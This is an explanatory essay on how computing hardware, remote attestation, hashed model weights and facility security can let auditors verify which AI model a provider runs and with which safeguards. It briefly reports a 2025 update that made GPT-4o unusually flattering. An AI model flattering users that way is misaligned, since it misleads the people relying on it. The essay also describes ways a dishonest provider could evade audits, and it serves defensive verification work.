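# What safety properties computing infrastructure can certify about the models it runs

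## What a claim about a model running on a machine consists of

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. Most people who depend on a model never see these machines and know only the model's name and what the provider has told them about it. But chips, network equipment and data centre staff can record which model someone loaded, what software ran beside it, how much computing a job used and what data left the building. Researchers in computer security and AI governance want to turn these records into proof that a customer, an auditor or a foreign government can check without relying on the provider's word. The value of that proof depends on exactly what the provider claims, and a single sentence about an AI service usually contains several claims.

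### Machines, models and parties

The model behind a chatbot consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can copy them, edit them, or quantise them, which means rounding the numbers to fewer digits so that the model needs fewer computing resources. Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output, as happens each time a chatbot replies.

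*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the physical equipment from the smallest part to the largest. An accelerator is a circuit board that holds an AI chip and its memory. A server contains several accelerators and their supporting parts, a cluster is a group of connected servers, and a data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters. Each server runs firmware (the low-level software that starts the device), then an operating system, then the serving software that loads the weights and passes requests to them. Most hosted services add a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider attaches to every conversation) and guardrails (filters or monitors that screen inputs or outputs). A 2022 report on hardware-enabled security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the physical platform as the first layer, whose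 protections help make the controls above it trustworthy. For example, if a filter keeps a log, whoever controls the operating system beneath it can falsify that log.

The developer trains the model. The operator, which may be the same company, runs the machines. Users send requests, and a regulator sets rules that some or all of these parties must follow. An auditor examines the developer or operator on behalf of everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing used in training, from evaluation, which measures or analyses what a system or an organisation is like.

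### One sentence, six claims

Take a hospital whose doctors use a chatbot hosted in someone else's data centre. The arrangement is an ordinary one by now: according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals*, OpenAI's customers for its healthcare chatbot at the start of 2026 included Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. Suppose the provider tells the hospital that the chatbot is the audited model, with its filters on, and safe. The hospital could reasonably hear six claims in that:

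- Identity: the model that answers the doctors has the same weights as the model the auditor examined.
- Integrity: nobody has altered those weights, or the software around them, since the audit.
- Process: a stated procedure really took place. The auditor's test ran on this model, and the filter screens the doctors' requests.
- Completeness: nothing else ran, such as an unfiltered copy of the model or a second program reading the patient notes.
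- Confinement: nothing left the facility that should have stayed there.
- Behaviour: the model will not do harm, for instance by recommending a dangerous dose.

Each of these can hold or fail independently of the others. The provider might serve the audited weights but switch off the filter, or run everything as promised with a model that gives bad advice. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses a coarser division, in which a claim that a system has some property asserts both that somebody evaluated a configuration and found the property there, and that later users reach that same configuration. An audit can be right about the configuration examined and still be useless to the hospital, because the hospital cannot tell whether it is using that configuration.

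Weighing evidence for any of the six requires a few terms from computer security. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. An auditor can publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights, and comparing hashes later shows whether a file is identical to the original. A quantised copy that answers almost identically and a sabotaged copy would both fail to match, and the hash can't be used to tell them apart.

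A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key and has not changed since it was signed. It does not show that the message is true. The check also depends on the private key staying secret. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that if a chip signs reports about its own state, anyone who obtains its private key can forge them.

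The prover makes a claim about a system, and the verifier checks the claim without having to trust the prover. Here the provider is the prover, and the hospital or its auditor is the verifier. The prover often doesn't trust the verifier either. Weights are valuable enough that a developer will not hand them to a stranger for inspection, so a usable check has to convince the verifier while revealing very little.

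A threat model specifies who might cheat, what they can do, and what the verifier can see. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes one that fits the hospital's position. The provider controls all the software that serves the model and wants to save money. It may swap in a cheaper model without looking at the traffic, recognise known audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, or try to imitate the genuine model's answers on arbitrary questions. The verifier can send ordinary chat requests, read a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of output, and compare them with a copy of the model that it trusts. Baker and colleagues consider a much stronger opponent, a state determined to hide what it is doing. A check that catches a provider trying to save money may be worthless against such a state.

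A model may also change without anyone cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis take routine maintenance as their baseline case. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not know whether their findings still held.

### Evidence for each claim

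The most direct evidence of a model's identity is remote attestation, in which the hardware records a hash of what it loads and signs a report of it. Without that, the hospital has only the provider's labels and the model's behaviour. The labels are poor evidence. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, from one account and with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 values of a "fingerprint" field that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each reply. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different values, and no single value accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of the replies under any name, even where the name included a date that supposedly pinned the version. A customer therefore cannot use the field to tell whether today's system is the audited one. These results do not show that the weights were changing,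 because OpenAI has not published precisely what the field means, and a different type of server might be enough to change it.

Testing a model's behaviour works better, within limits. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how often it chooses each of the software tools on offer, and its test caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models. The test also wrongly flagged 7 per cent of honest providers that had added their own system prompt, as hosts commonly do. A hospital that cancelled a contract on one such result would risk punishing an honest provider. Behavioural tests also give only statistical evidence that a model acts like the audited one on the questions asked, and a provider who learns the questions can prepare for them.

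Verifying integrity requires the same comparison of hashes, with two complications. First, a hash taken when the model was loaded can't reveal later tampering, so the verifier also needs reason to think that nobody could have interfered since then, which depends partly on physical security such as locks and cameras. Second, someone has to decide which components must stay unaltered. A provider can completely change a chatbot's manner by rewriting the system prompt, and the hash of the weights will still match. A claim of integrity is therefore of little use unless it lists the components it covers.

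The evidence for a claim about process is a record of an event. In the taxonomy of *Beyond Training* (2026), monitoring produces evidence about what a system is doing, verification gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement limits what the system does. For example, a log of filtered requests is monitoring, a signature over that log from protected hardware would be verification, and a gate that blocks any reply the filter has not passed would be enforcement. Providers mostly offer customers the log. *Beyond Training* rates attestation that inference ran inside protected hardware as "near-term", noting that the infrastructure has the capability but customers cannot reach it through the provider's interface. Even a perfect record of this kind would show only that the filter ran, not how many dangerous replies it let through.

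Completeness is harder to show than any of these. One good record can show that a job took place, but ruling out other jobs requires coverage of every machine that could have run one. Brundage and colleagues treat this "completeness problem" as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits, where the auditor has to confirm that nobody has left out a relevant system, training run or decision process. Evidence could come from comparing the computing that a cluster could have done with the jobs its operator reported, or from the network traffic entering and leaving the data center.

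That traffic is also the natural evidence for confinement. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the underlying data, and an auditor can later pick hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The design assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic through the gateway. It also separates the two claims, since Cankaya and colleagues note that taps at the perimeter make it hard to get a secret job's results out but do not directly prevent the job from running. That may be most of what a hospital worried about patient records wants, though it would not hinder a secret job whose results are used inside the building.

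The remaining claims are about behaviour, and the evidence for them comes from evaluation, which includes test results, attempts by specialists to provoke harmful answers, and reports of incidents in use. Developers sometimes assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Infrastructure can show that a test result belongs to the model now running, but a verified machine can still run a harmful model. The word "safe" is also ambiguous in a way that matters in procurement. Brundage and colleagues use "safety" to mean that a system works without causing significant harm, and "security" to mean that the system and its data are protected against theft or manipulation. A hospital buying a system could mistake excellent evidence of security for evidence of safety.

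### Four questions about a whole operator

The hospital asks about one service. A government that has agreed to limits on AI needs to know about everything a company or a rival state does with its chips, and Baker and colleagues wrote their framework for that case. It covers large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. The prover first declares which clusters it owns and what it uses them for, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The verifier then has four subgoals:

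- 1A: check that the prover reports its declared uses accurately, so that the models and outputs came about as it says.
- 1B: taking those reports as accurate, check that the declared uses comply with the rules.
- 2A: check that the prover has accounted for the computing in its known data centres, with no undeclared workloads on them.
- 2B: check that there are no hidden clusters.

If all four hold, all large-scale use complies. Baker and colleagues started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct (roughly 1A) and complete (2A and 2B). They added 1B because a prover can honestly declare something the rules forbid.

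The framework is most useful for finding where a scheme is weak. Someone who wants to break the rules needs to get past only one subgoal and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is about the chance at the weakest point. Suppose a regime would detect cheating with 95 per cent probability under 1A, 1B and 2A, but only 20 per cent under 2B, which covers hidden clusters. A rational cheater would build a hidden cluster, and the regime would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. This heuristic ignores the cost of building a hidden cluster and the possibility of spreading a violation thinly over several subgoals.

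Subgoal 1A covers identity, integrity and whether a test or filter ran, while 1B covers whether it was the one the rules require. Completeness corresponds to 2A and 2B together. Confinement has no subgoal of its own because the framework accounts for computing, not data, although Cankaya and colleagues use the traffic leaving a building as evidence for 2A. Behaviour fits the framework least well, because 1B involves testing a model against technical rules, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as requiring a given benchmark score may fail to capture its purpose, for example preventing harmful capabilities.

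Few claims need all four. Baker and colleagues say 1A is enough to check that a company runs the model it advertises and not a cheaper one. If that is the hospital's only concern, it can ignore hidden data centres. If it also wants to know whether another program on the same servers is reading its patients' notes, it needs something like 2A for those servers, even though the amounts of computing are far below the scale the framework is meant for. A regulator enforcing a ban on deploying a model must also consider hidden clusters.

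### Where the idea came from

Much of this thinking goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which responded to a wave of corporate ethics principles that nobody outside the companies could check. It proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", defined as falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can bear on how likely they are to be true. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof. The paper grouped the means of supporting such claims into institutions (such as outside audits), software and hardware. One of its hardware examples was assurance that a cloud AI service is not running a weaker model than it advertises. Such assurance relies on protected areas of a processor, which at the time existed on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised chips that increasingly ran AI, and the paper urged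 industry and universities to develop hardware security features for those chips. It also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that designers of data centres should treat verifiability as a security property in its own right. Verifiability here means the ability of an operator or user to make verifiable claims to third parties about how the centre is configured and what it is doing. Chips that can attest to their own state already exist, in what Aarne called a patchwork. Aarne proposed extending them across the whole facility and combining them with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras, on which interference leaves a visible trace. An operator could then show, for example, that a particular model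 is running with particular safeguards, without disclosing the weights. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a similar possibility, in which developers could prove that a model passed certain safety evaluations and data centres could prove that nobody has altered the workloads they host.

Aarne acknowledged that parts of the technology still need research. Precise standards for what an operator must be able to prove are also needed, and they may take as long to develop. Without them, a government cannot require verifiability or write it into an agreement with another state.

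## How hardware proves which software and weights were loaded

Remote attestation is the hospital's best evidence that it is using the audited model, but a standard attestation report does not cover the model. Engineers developed the technique to check operating systems and programs, so the report contains measurements, which are hashes of each piece of software taken as it loads.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

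At the factory, the manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each processor's fuses and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. As ACM Queue explains, anyone can then trace a signature made by the chip back to the hardware vendor. The key and the small program that runs first on the chip form the root of trust. If either is faulty, the later steps will not reveal the fault.

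The provider runs its software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory and code the operator's other software cannot read or alter. This is called confidential computing. In cloud data centres the TEE is often a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called the hypervisor lets several of them share one server. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything inside the virtual machines it manages. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, though the operator can still switch the virtual machine off.

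During start-up, each component hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the operating system's kernel, for example, and the kernel hashes the programs it starts. The hashes go into a protected register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ∥ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining two values end to end. Each value depends on the one before it, so the final value identifies all the components and their loading order. Once a malicious program is running, it can add entries to the chain, but it cannot remove the entry that an earlier component made for it.

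Intel TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial memory and four more for what loads afterwards. According to the AI company Cohere's customer documentation, one of these four covers the virtual firmware, two cover the kernel, boot settings and operating system, and one covers the workload, such as the inference software. The machine also keeps a readable log of everything it measured. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes how a verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from the log's entries and checks that the result equals the signed register value. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would produce a result that doesn't match the register.

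To get a report, the verifier sends the machine a nonce, a new random number. The signed report has to include that number, so the provider can't reuse an old report from when the right software was running. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes the signing on Intel machines. The virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module and passes it to a separate protected program on the same server, which signs it with an Intel-certified key.

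The software inside the TEE can also include a short message in the report, often a public key. If the hospital encrypts its requests to that key, only the attested machine can read them. Without that step, the provider could show the hospital a valid report from one machine and process the doctors' requests on another.

The verifier then checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the ones it expects, called reference values. Even when everything matches, some judgement is still needed. For example, Cohere tells customers in its documentation that a warning about out-of-date Intel firmware can be acceptable, depending on which security flaws the newer version fixes. Somebody also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security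 if it only files reports that nobody reads.

### Adding the GPU

A report from the CPU doesn't cover the graphics processor (GPU), where most of a large model's computation runs. NVIDIA's GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it works only alongside a CPU that has its own TEE. NVIDIA has published little about the internals, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed them by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its drivers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting sequence.

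Each GPU has an identity key in its fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret stored in the fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation reports. Software in the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from that key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The software uses its own stored copy of the root because a compromised driver might supply a false one. It checks an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates, then fetches the GPU's report, which contains 64 records of hashed firmware and settings. It compares these records with the reference values NVIDIA supplies for each driver and firmware version. If every record matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

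The hospital now needs to know that the GPU it has checked belongs to the virtual machine it has checked. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential machines, combines the GPU's and CPU's evidence in one report. At Cohere, an NVIDIA service checks the GPU evidence, and the result goes into a single token covering both processors.

Data moving between the two processors passes through ordinary memory that the operator can see, so the sender encrypts it first. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, reports that the H100's own memory is not encrypted, although product descriptions often say that it is. A firewall blocks outside access to that memory, and the design assumes that nobody will open the chip package and probe the connections inside.

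The H100's protection also had gaps. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that some control information travelled unencrypted beside the encrypted commands. An operator could use it to follow the GPU's activity, and interfering with it could partly undermine the integrity of what the GPU executes. They also found that the host could still read 1,042 register fields in confidential mode, and NVIDIA has not documented what these fields do. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. A valid GPU report establishes that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but outsiders know only part of what that firmware protects.

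### Getting the weights into the report

The measurements so far cover only firmware, settings and the operating system. The weights are stored on a disk, and the serving software reads them after the machine has started. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that attesting a model version requires extra engineering to measure the model, which not all deployments have done. Without it, a provider can produce a valid report from a genuine chip while running any model.

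To fix this, measured code hashes the weights and puts the result in the report. In this example, the hashes are invented and cut to four characters. The register starts at 0000. The firmware's hash is a3f1, so the register becomes H(0000 ∥ a3f1), say 9d04. The operating system and the loader (the program that reads the weights) together have the hash 77c0, and the register becomes c61e. The loader then hashes the audited weights, gets 5e2b, and extends the register to 18fa, which the auditor has published as the reference value.

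| What the provider runs | Firmware | System and loader | Weights | Final register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audited configuration | a3f1 | 77c0 | 5e2b | 18fa |
| One weight changed | a3f1 | 77c0 | e907 | 42d3 |
| A quantised copy | a3f1 | 77c0 | b16c | 70a5 |
| A loader that records a false hash for other weights | a3f1 | 0d98 | 5e2b | 6f4c |

The hospital would reject every row except the first, however small the change to the weights. If the provider has a good reason to serve the quantised copy, the auditor can test that copy and publish 70a5 as a second accepted value.

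The last row shows why the loader must itself be measured. A provider could write a loader that reports 5e2b whatever it loads, but the system would have hashed that loader before running it, and the resulting hash, 0d98, would reveal the substitution. The evidence about the weights therefore depends on the auditor having approved a reliable loader. The weights' hash also won't reveal quantisation if the loader rounds the numbers after hashing the file. The verifier can then detect the rounding only from the measurement of the loader and its settings.

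A working system must also prevent the file from changing between the check and its use. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. It splits the model files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a 32-byte root hash represent 140 gigabytes of weights. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the kernel's start-up instructions, which the hardware measures. The kernel then checks every block it reads from the disk against the root hash and returns an error if any bit is wrong. The attestation report covers the weights before the machine has read any of them, because the measured system cannot read any other weights from that disk.

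*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* achieves the same goal with a loader that hashes the data in memory and passes those exact bytes to the model software without reopening the file. Besides the main weights, the loader also checks the configuration files, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. An auditor who recorded only the base model's hash would miss a new adapter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also hashes the base model and adapter together. It does this once, at start-up, and includes the result in every later attestation to avoid hashing a huge file for each request.

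### Where the expected values come from

A verifier that receives the value 18fa needs to know whether that is the value to expect. If the software and weights are open, it can compute the expected value itself. For software, this requires a reproducible build, a procedure that turns the same source code into the same file, bit for bit, every time. Anyone can then build the published code, hash the result and compare. Tinfoil offers an equivalent check for weights. A customer can download the same version of an open model, run Tinfoil's packaging tool and see whether the root hash matches.

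The hospital's provider probably keeps its code and weights secret. In that case, the hospital can confirm that it gets the same model every day, but it must trust the provider about what that model is. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces the objection that a hash identifies a program but guarantees nothing about what it does to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. An auditor with access to the secret files can partly fill this gap by computing the hash and publishing it with the audit's findings.

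Secret source code raises a further difficulty, because the auditor reads source code while the hardware measures the finished program. Imamura builds on a method from Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) in which a TEE compiles the secret code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the result. The compiling software has to be public, since otherwise the verifier would merely be trusting whoever supplied that instead. A public compiler with malicious code hidden in it would still defeat the scheme. (Imamura's main proposal extends the method to the results of automated audits.)

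Reference values also change with every update, so a dishonest provider could approve a malicious version of its software, use it briefly against one customer and then delete the evidence. A transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not silently changed or removed, makes this much harder. If customers' software refuses to deal with any machine whose measurements are not in the log, the provider can't use the malicious version without leaving a permanent public record of it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that the log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected its entries. If nobody does, the malicious version may cause harm before it is discovered.

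### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has put most of these parts into one deployed system. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* made five promises about it in 2024. The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Technical measures enforce this, whereas other services rely on policy. Apple's staff have no privileged access that could bypass the protections, even during an outage. An attacker cannot target a particular user without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers can verify that the software in production is the software they inspected.

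The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in Apple's public log can decrypt it. Apple publishes the software images within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available. A device may therefore rely on a release for some weeks before any outsider can examine it, but the log ensures that the release will still be on record when they do.

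Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips. In June 2026, its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the service would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. There, Apple combines confidential computing with a requirement to publish and attest the host software outside the virtual machine. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so that a fault at one vendor would not be enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in the service's full protections over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would continue in parallel and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

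All five promises concern privacy and outsiders' ability to check it. Apple says that model files on its original servers have the same protection against alteration as code, which helps with identity and integrity.

### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

In the arrangements described so far, a customer who gets a bad report can refuse to send data. But a developer that has already delivered a model's weights to a customer's data centre can't get them back by refusing to communicate. The developer can therefore encrypt the weights before delivery and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation.

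In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The machine that wants to run the model requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its CPU, and its GPU if the developer requires it, produce attestation evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the delivery. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, and confirms that nothing has been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. If the checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can open it. If anything fails to match, the machine gets no key. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

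The public demonstration shows less than this. It runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite passes all 91 checks, which shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but it uses made-up root certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. That would be evidence about real hardware, but a developer would still have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

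Who receives the key also matters. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of the software managing a group of machines may retain access to the inside of a confidential virtual machine, even though the hypervisor has none. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore measures the AI application separately and releases secrets only to that application. Key release also protects only the encrypted copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers only the period when the model is answering requests, and it excludes risks such as insecure backups of the weights.

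### What it costs

Protection that halved a server's output would be too expensive for most providers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance loss on a server with eight B200 GPUs, which belong to the generation after Hopper. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off, using the same machine and disks. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, but testing both settings on the same hardware leaves little room to skew the comparison in favor of confidential computing.

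| Workload | Hardware | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | One B200 | Under 1% in typical use |
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, long replies | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same model, long replies | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| The same model, short replies | Eight B200s | About 14% |
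| Training, standard 16-bit precision | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

Calculation on the GPU itself takes almost no extra time, but communication with the CPU does. The encrypted control channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU hands the GPU a job. A small model running on vLLM, a popular serving program, needed about 185 of these hand-offs for every step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Output fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of jobs and submitting it as one. The 34 to 39 per cent loss in the table also came from communication, because the GPU stood idle while each new token travelled back to the CPU. Moving that transfer into the background removed nearly all of the loss.

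Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes 10 to 18 per cent of the capacity of the links, and software can't remove this overhead. The effect on performance is smaller for long replies, because reading the prompt requires a burst of communication between GPUs and a long reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 per cent for replies of 256 tokens, 10.1 per cent for 512 and 1.1 per cent for 2,048, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points. A hospital chatbot that gives short answers to long questions could easily lose closer to 10 per cent than the headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent.

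Results on older hardware are worse. Schambach and colleagues measured throughput losses of 35 to 63 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, with the largest losses when the server handled few requests at once. Much of the difference probably lies in the software rather than the newer chips, because standard software on a B200 also lost more than a third of its throughput.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Tinfoil found that checking every block made loading a model from a fast disk about 80 per cent slower. The slowdown ends once the server has started and the weights are in the GPU's memory. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84 per cent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation.

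### How many GPUs one protected system can include

Confidential mode can now work across several GPUs, which the largest models need. In mid-2025, Gu, Stephen and colleagues reported that NVIDIA had disabled this feature for Hopper in its then-current release, and the test machine in their 2026 paper still lacked it. But Tinfoil (2026) reported in June that the policy organisation Pour Demain had run a model of about 744 billion parameters confidentially across eight H200s. The overhead was 33 to 38 per cent, including tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. Asad and Grunseid used eight Blackwell GPUs that communicated over encrypted links.

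Confidential computing is harder to extend beyond a single server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on their machine blocks the fast, direct data exchange between GPUs in different servers. The data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, and they did not measure how much time that takes. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Tech Edition reported in June 2026 that production had begun (*NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*). In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises near-native speed at that scale.

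So a provider can now attest a model that spans eight GPUs in one server, and Rubin extends this to a rack. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system. False alarms become expensive at this size. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, and that some AI supercomputers cannot run unless almost every component is available. An operator that sees frequent false failures will be tempted to ignore them, and may then ignore a real one too.

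### What a valid report leaves open

If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over the serving software after start-up, without loading any new measured file, the registers keep their values. A second report with a fresh nonce won't reveal the attack, because it will contain the same measurements. Some systems narrow this gap by measuring more. Linux, for example, can hash each file that programs open and add the hash to the chain. Apple limits the damage by regularly restarting the software that handles requests. Neither method shows the verifier what the software is doing as it runs.

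The evidence also depends on trusting the hardware vendor. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, writes their closed firmware, issues the root certificate, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. A hospital may find that acceptable, since NVIDIA has little reason to help a chatbot provider cheat. A government checking a rival state's data centres, or one that suspects the vendor's government of interfering, has more reason to object. Even if the vendor is honest, the evidence becomes unreliable if somebody extracts a key from a chip by physical attack.

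Finally, the measured code has to be correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. Attestation cannot ensure that the program is correctly constructed. Suppose the hospital's auditor approves a loader with a bug that makes it load an unchecked file whenever the checked one is missing. The loader's measurement will still match its reference value, because the auditor approved the version with the bug.

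## What physical and operational security of the facility adds

The company that has to prove something about a model usually has physical control of the machine that runs it. A TEE shuts out the operator's other software, but the operator can also open the server. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* extracted cryptographic keys from current Intel and AMD servers using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these sometimes included the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines, which an attacker could use to run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without any TEE protection.

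With an extracted attestation key, a dishonest provider could send the hospital a flawless report about the audited model while a different model answers its doctors. Requiring the latest firmware would not help, because the researchers' machines already had it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope, so it does not promise that its TEEs will resist them. Buyers can easily miss that limit. For example, RAND's reference guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

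A chip's signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the custody of the chip. Researchers who had attacked older Intel processors a month earlier reached a similar conclusion about networks that let anyone contribute a machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that they advised these networks to require further permission before trusting a newcomer.

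The hospital can be better protected when someone other than the provider has custody of the servers. If the provider rents them from a large cloud company, the provider's staff may never enter the building, and the cloud company gains little by helping one tenant cheat. The hospital still needs evidence that the attested chip is in that building, since a standard report identifies the chip but not its location. If the provider owns the data centre, or if the prover is a government, the verifier has to rely on controls that the prover runs.

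### Doors, guards and seals

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a facility meant to resist the most capable states. Every entrance to the protected rooms has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs a continuous escort.

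Restricting access supports a claim of integrity, because fewer people could have interfered with the machines since the weights were loaded. That support fails if anyone admitted is dishonest. The draft standard grades staff by sensitivity and repeats their background checks every 13 to 18 months, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can do only limited vetting and may need government help.

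A more basic difficulty for certification is that, under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facility. That is reasonable if the threat is a foreign spy, but the guards work for the company, and the hospital wants to know whether the company itself is cheating.

Two-person rules have the same weakness. The draft calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models, for instance by giving each person part of a cryptographic key. This supports integrity. If switching off a filter needs both approvals, it also supports a claim about process. Two dishonest employees can defeat the rule by colluding, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs. Rotation won't help if a manager orders both employees to go along. An auditor could hold one part of the key instead, but the provider would then need the auditor's cooperation for every update.

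Tamper-evident enclosures protect the custody of the chip directly. A seal on a server can show that somebody opened it, if an inspector checks the seal and can recognise a replacement. The SL5 draft also calls for chips that detect tampering, and suggests that they might respond by erasing sensitive data. Routine repairs make inspection difficult. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. An inspector would find many seals broken for good reasons and need a record of each repair to identify the exceptions.

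Cameras could provide that record. Aarne proposes giving third parties direct access to them, so that the operator can't choose which footage to hand over. Cameras can still miss what happens outside their view or what a technician's body blocks. They may also conflict with secrecy, since the SL5 draft prohibits cameras and microphones in the protected rooms. That rule is about conferencing equipment, but read literally it would also prohibit a verifier's cameras.

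### Knowing the chips and their suppliers

An inventory lists each chip's identity and location. It supports claims of identity because the verifier can refuse reports from any chip that is not on the list. A key extracted from an unlisted server would then be useless. Any accounting for undeclared workloads also has to start with the inventory. The inventory fails if the operator leaves chips off the list, or if a listed chip goes out for repair and somebody extracts its key before it returns. It therefore has to cover each chip from before installation until disposal.

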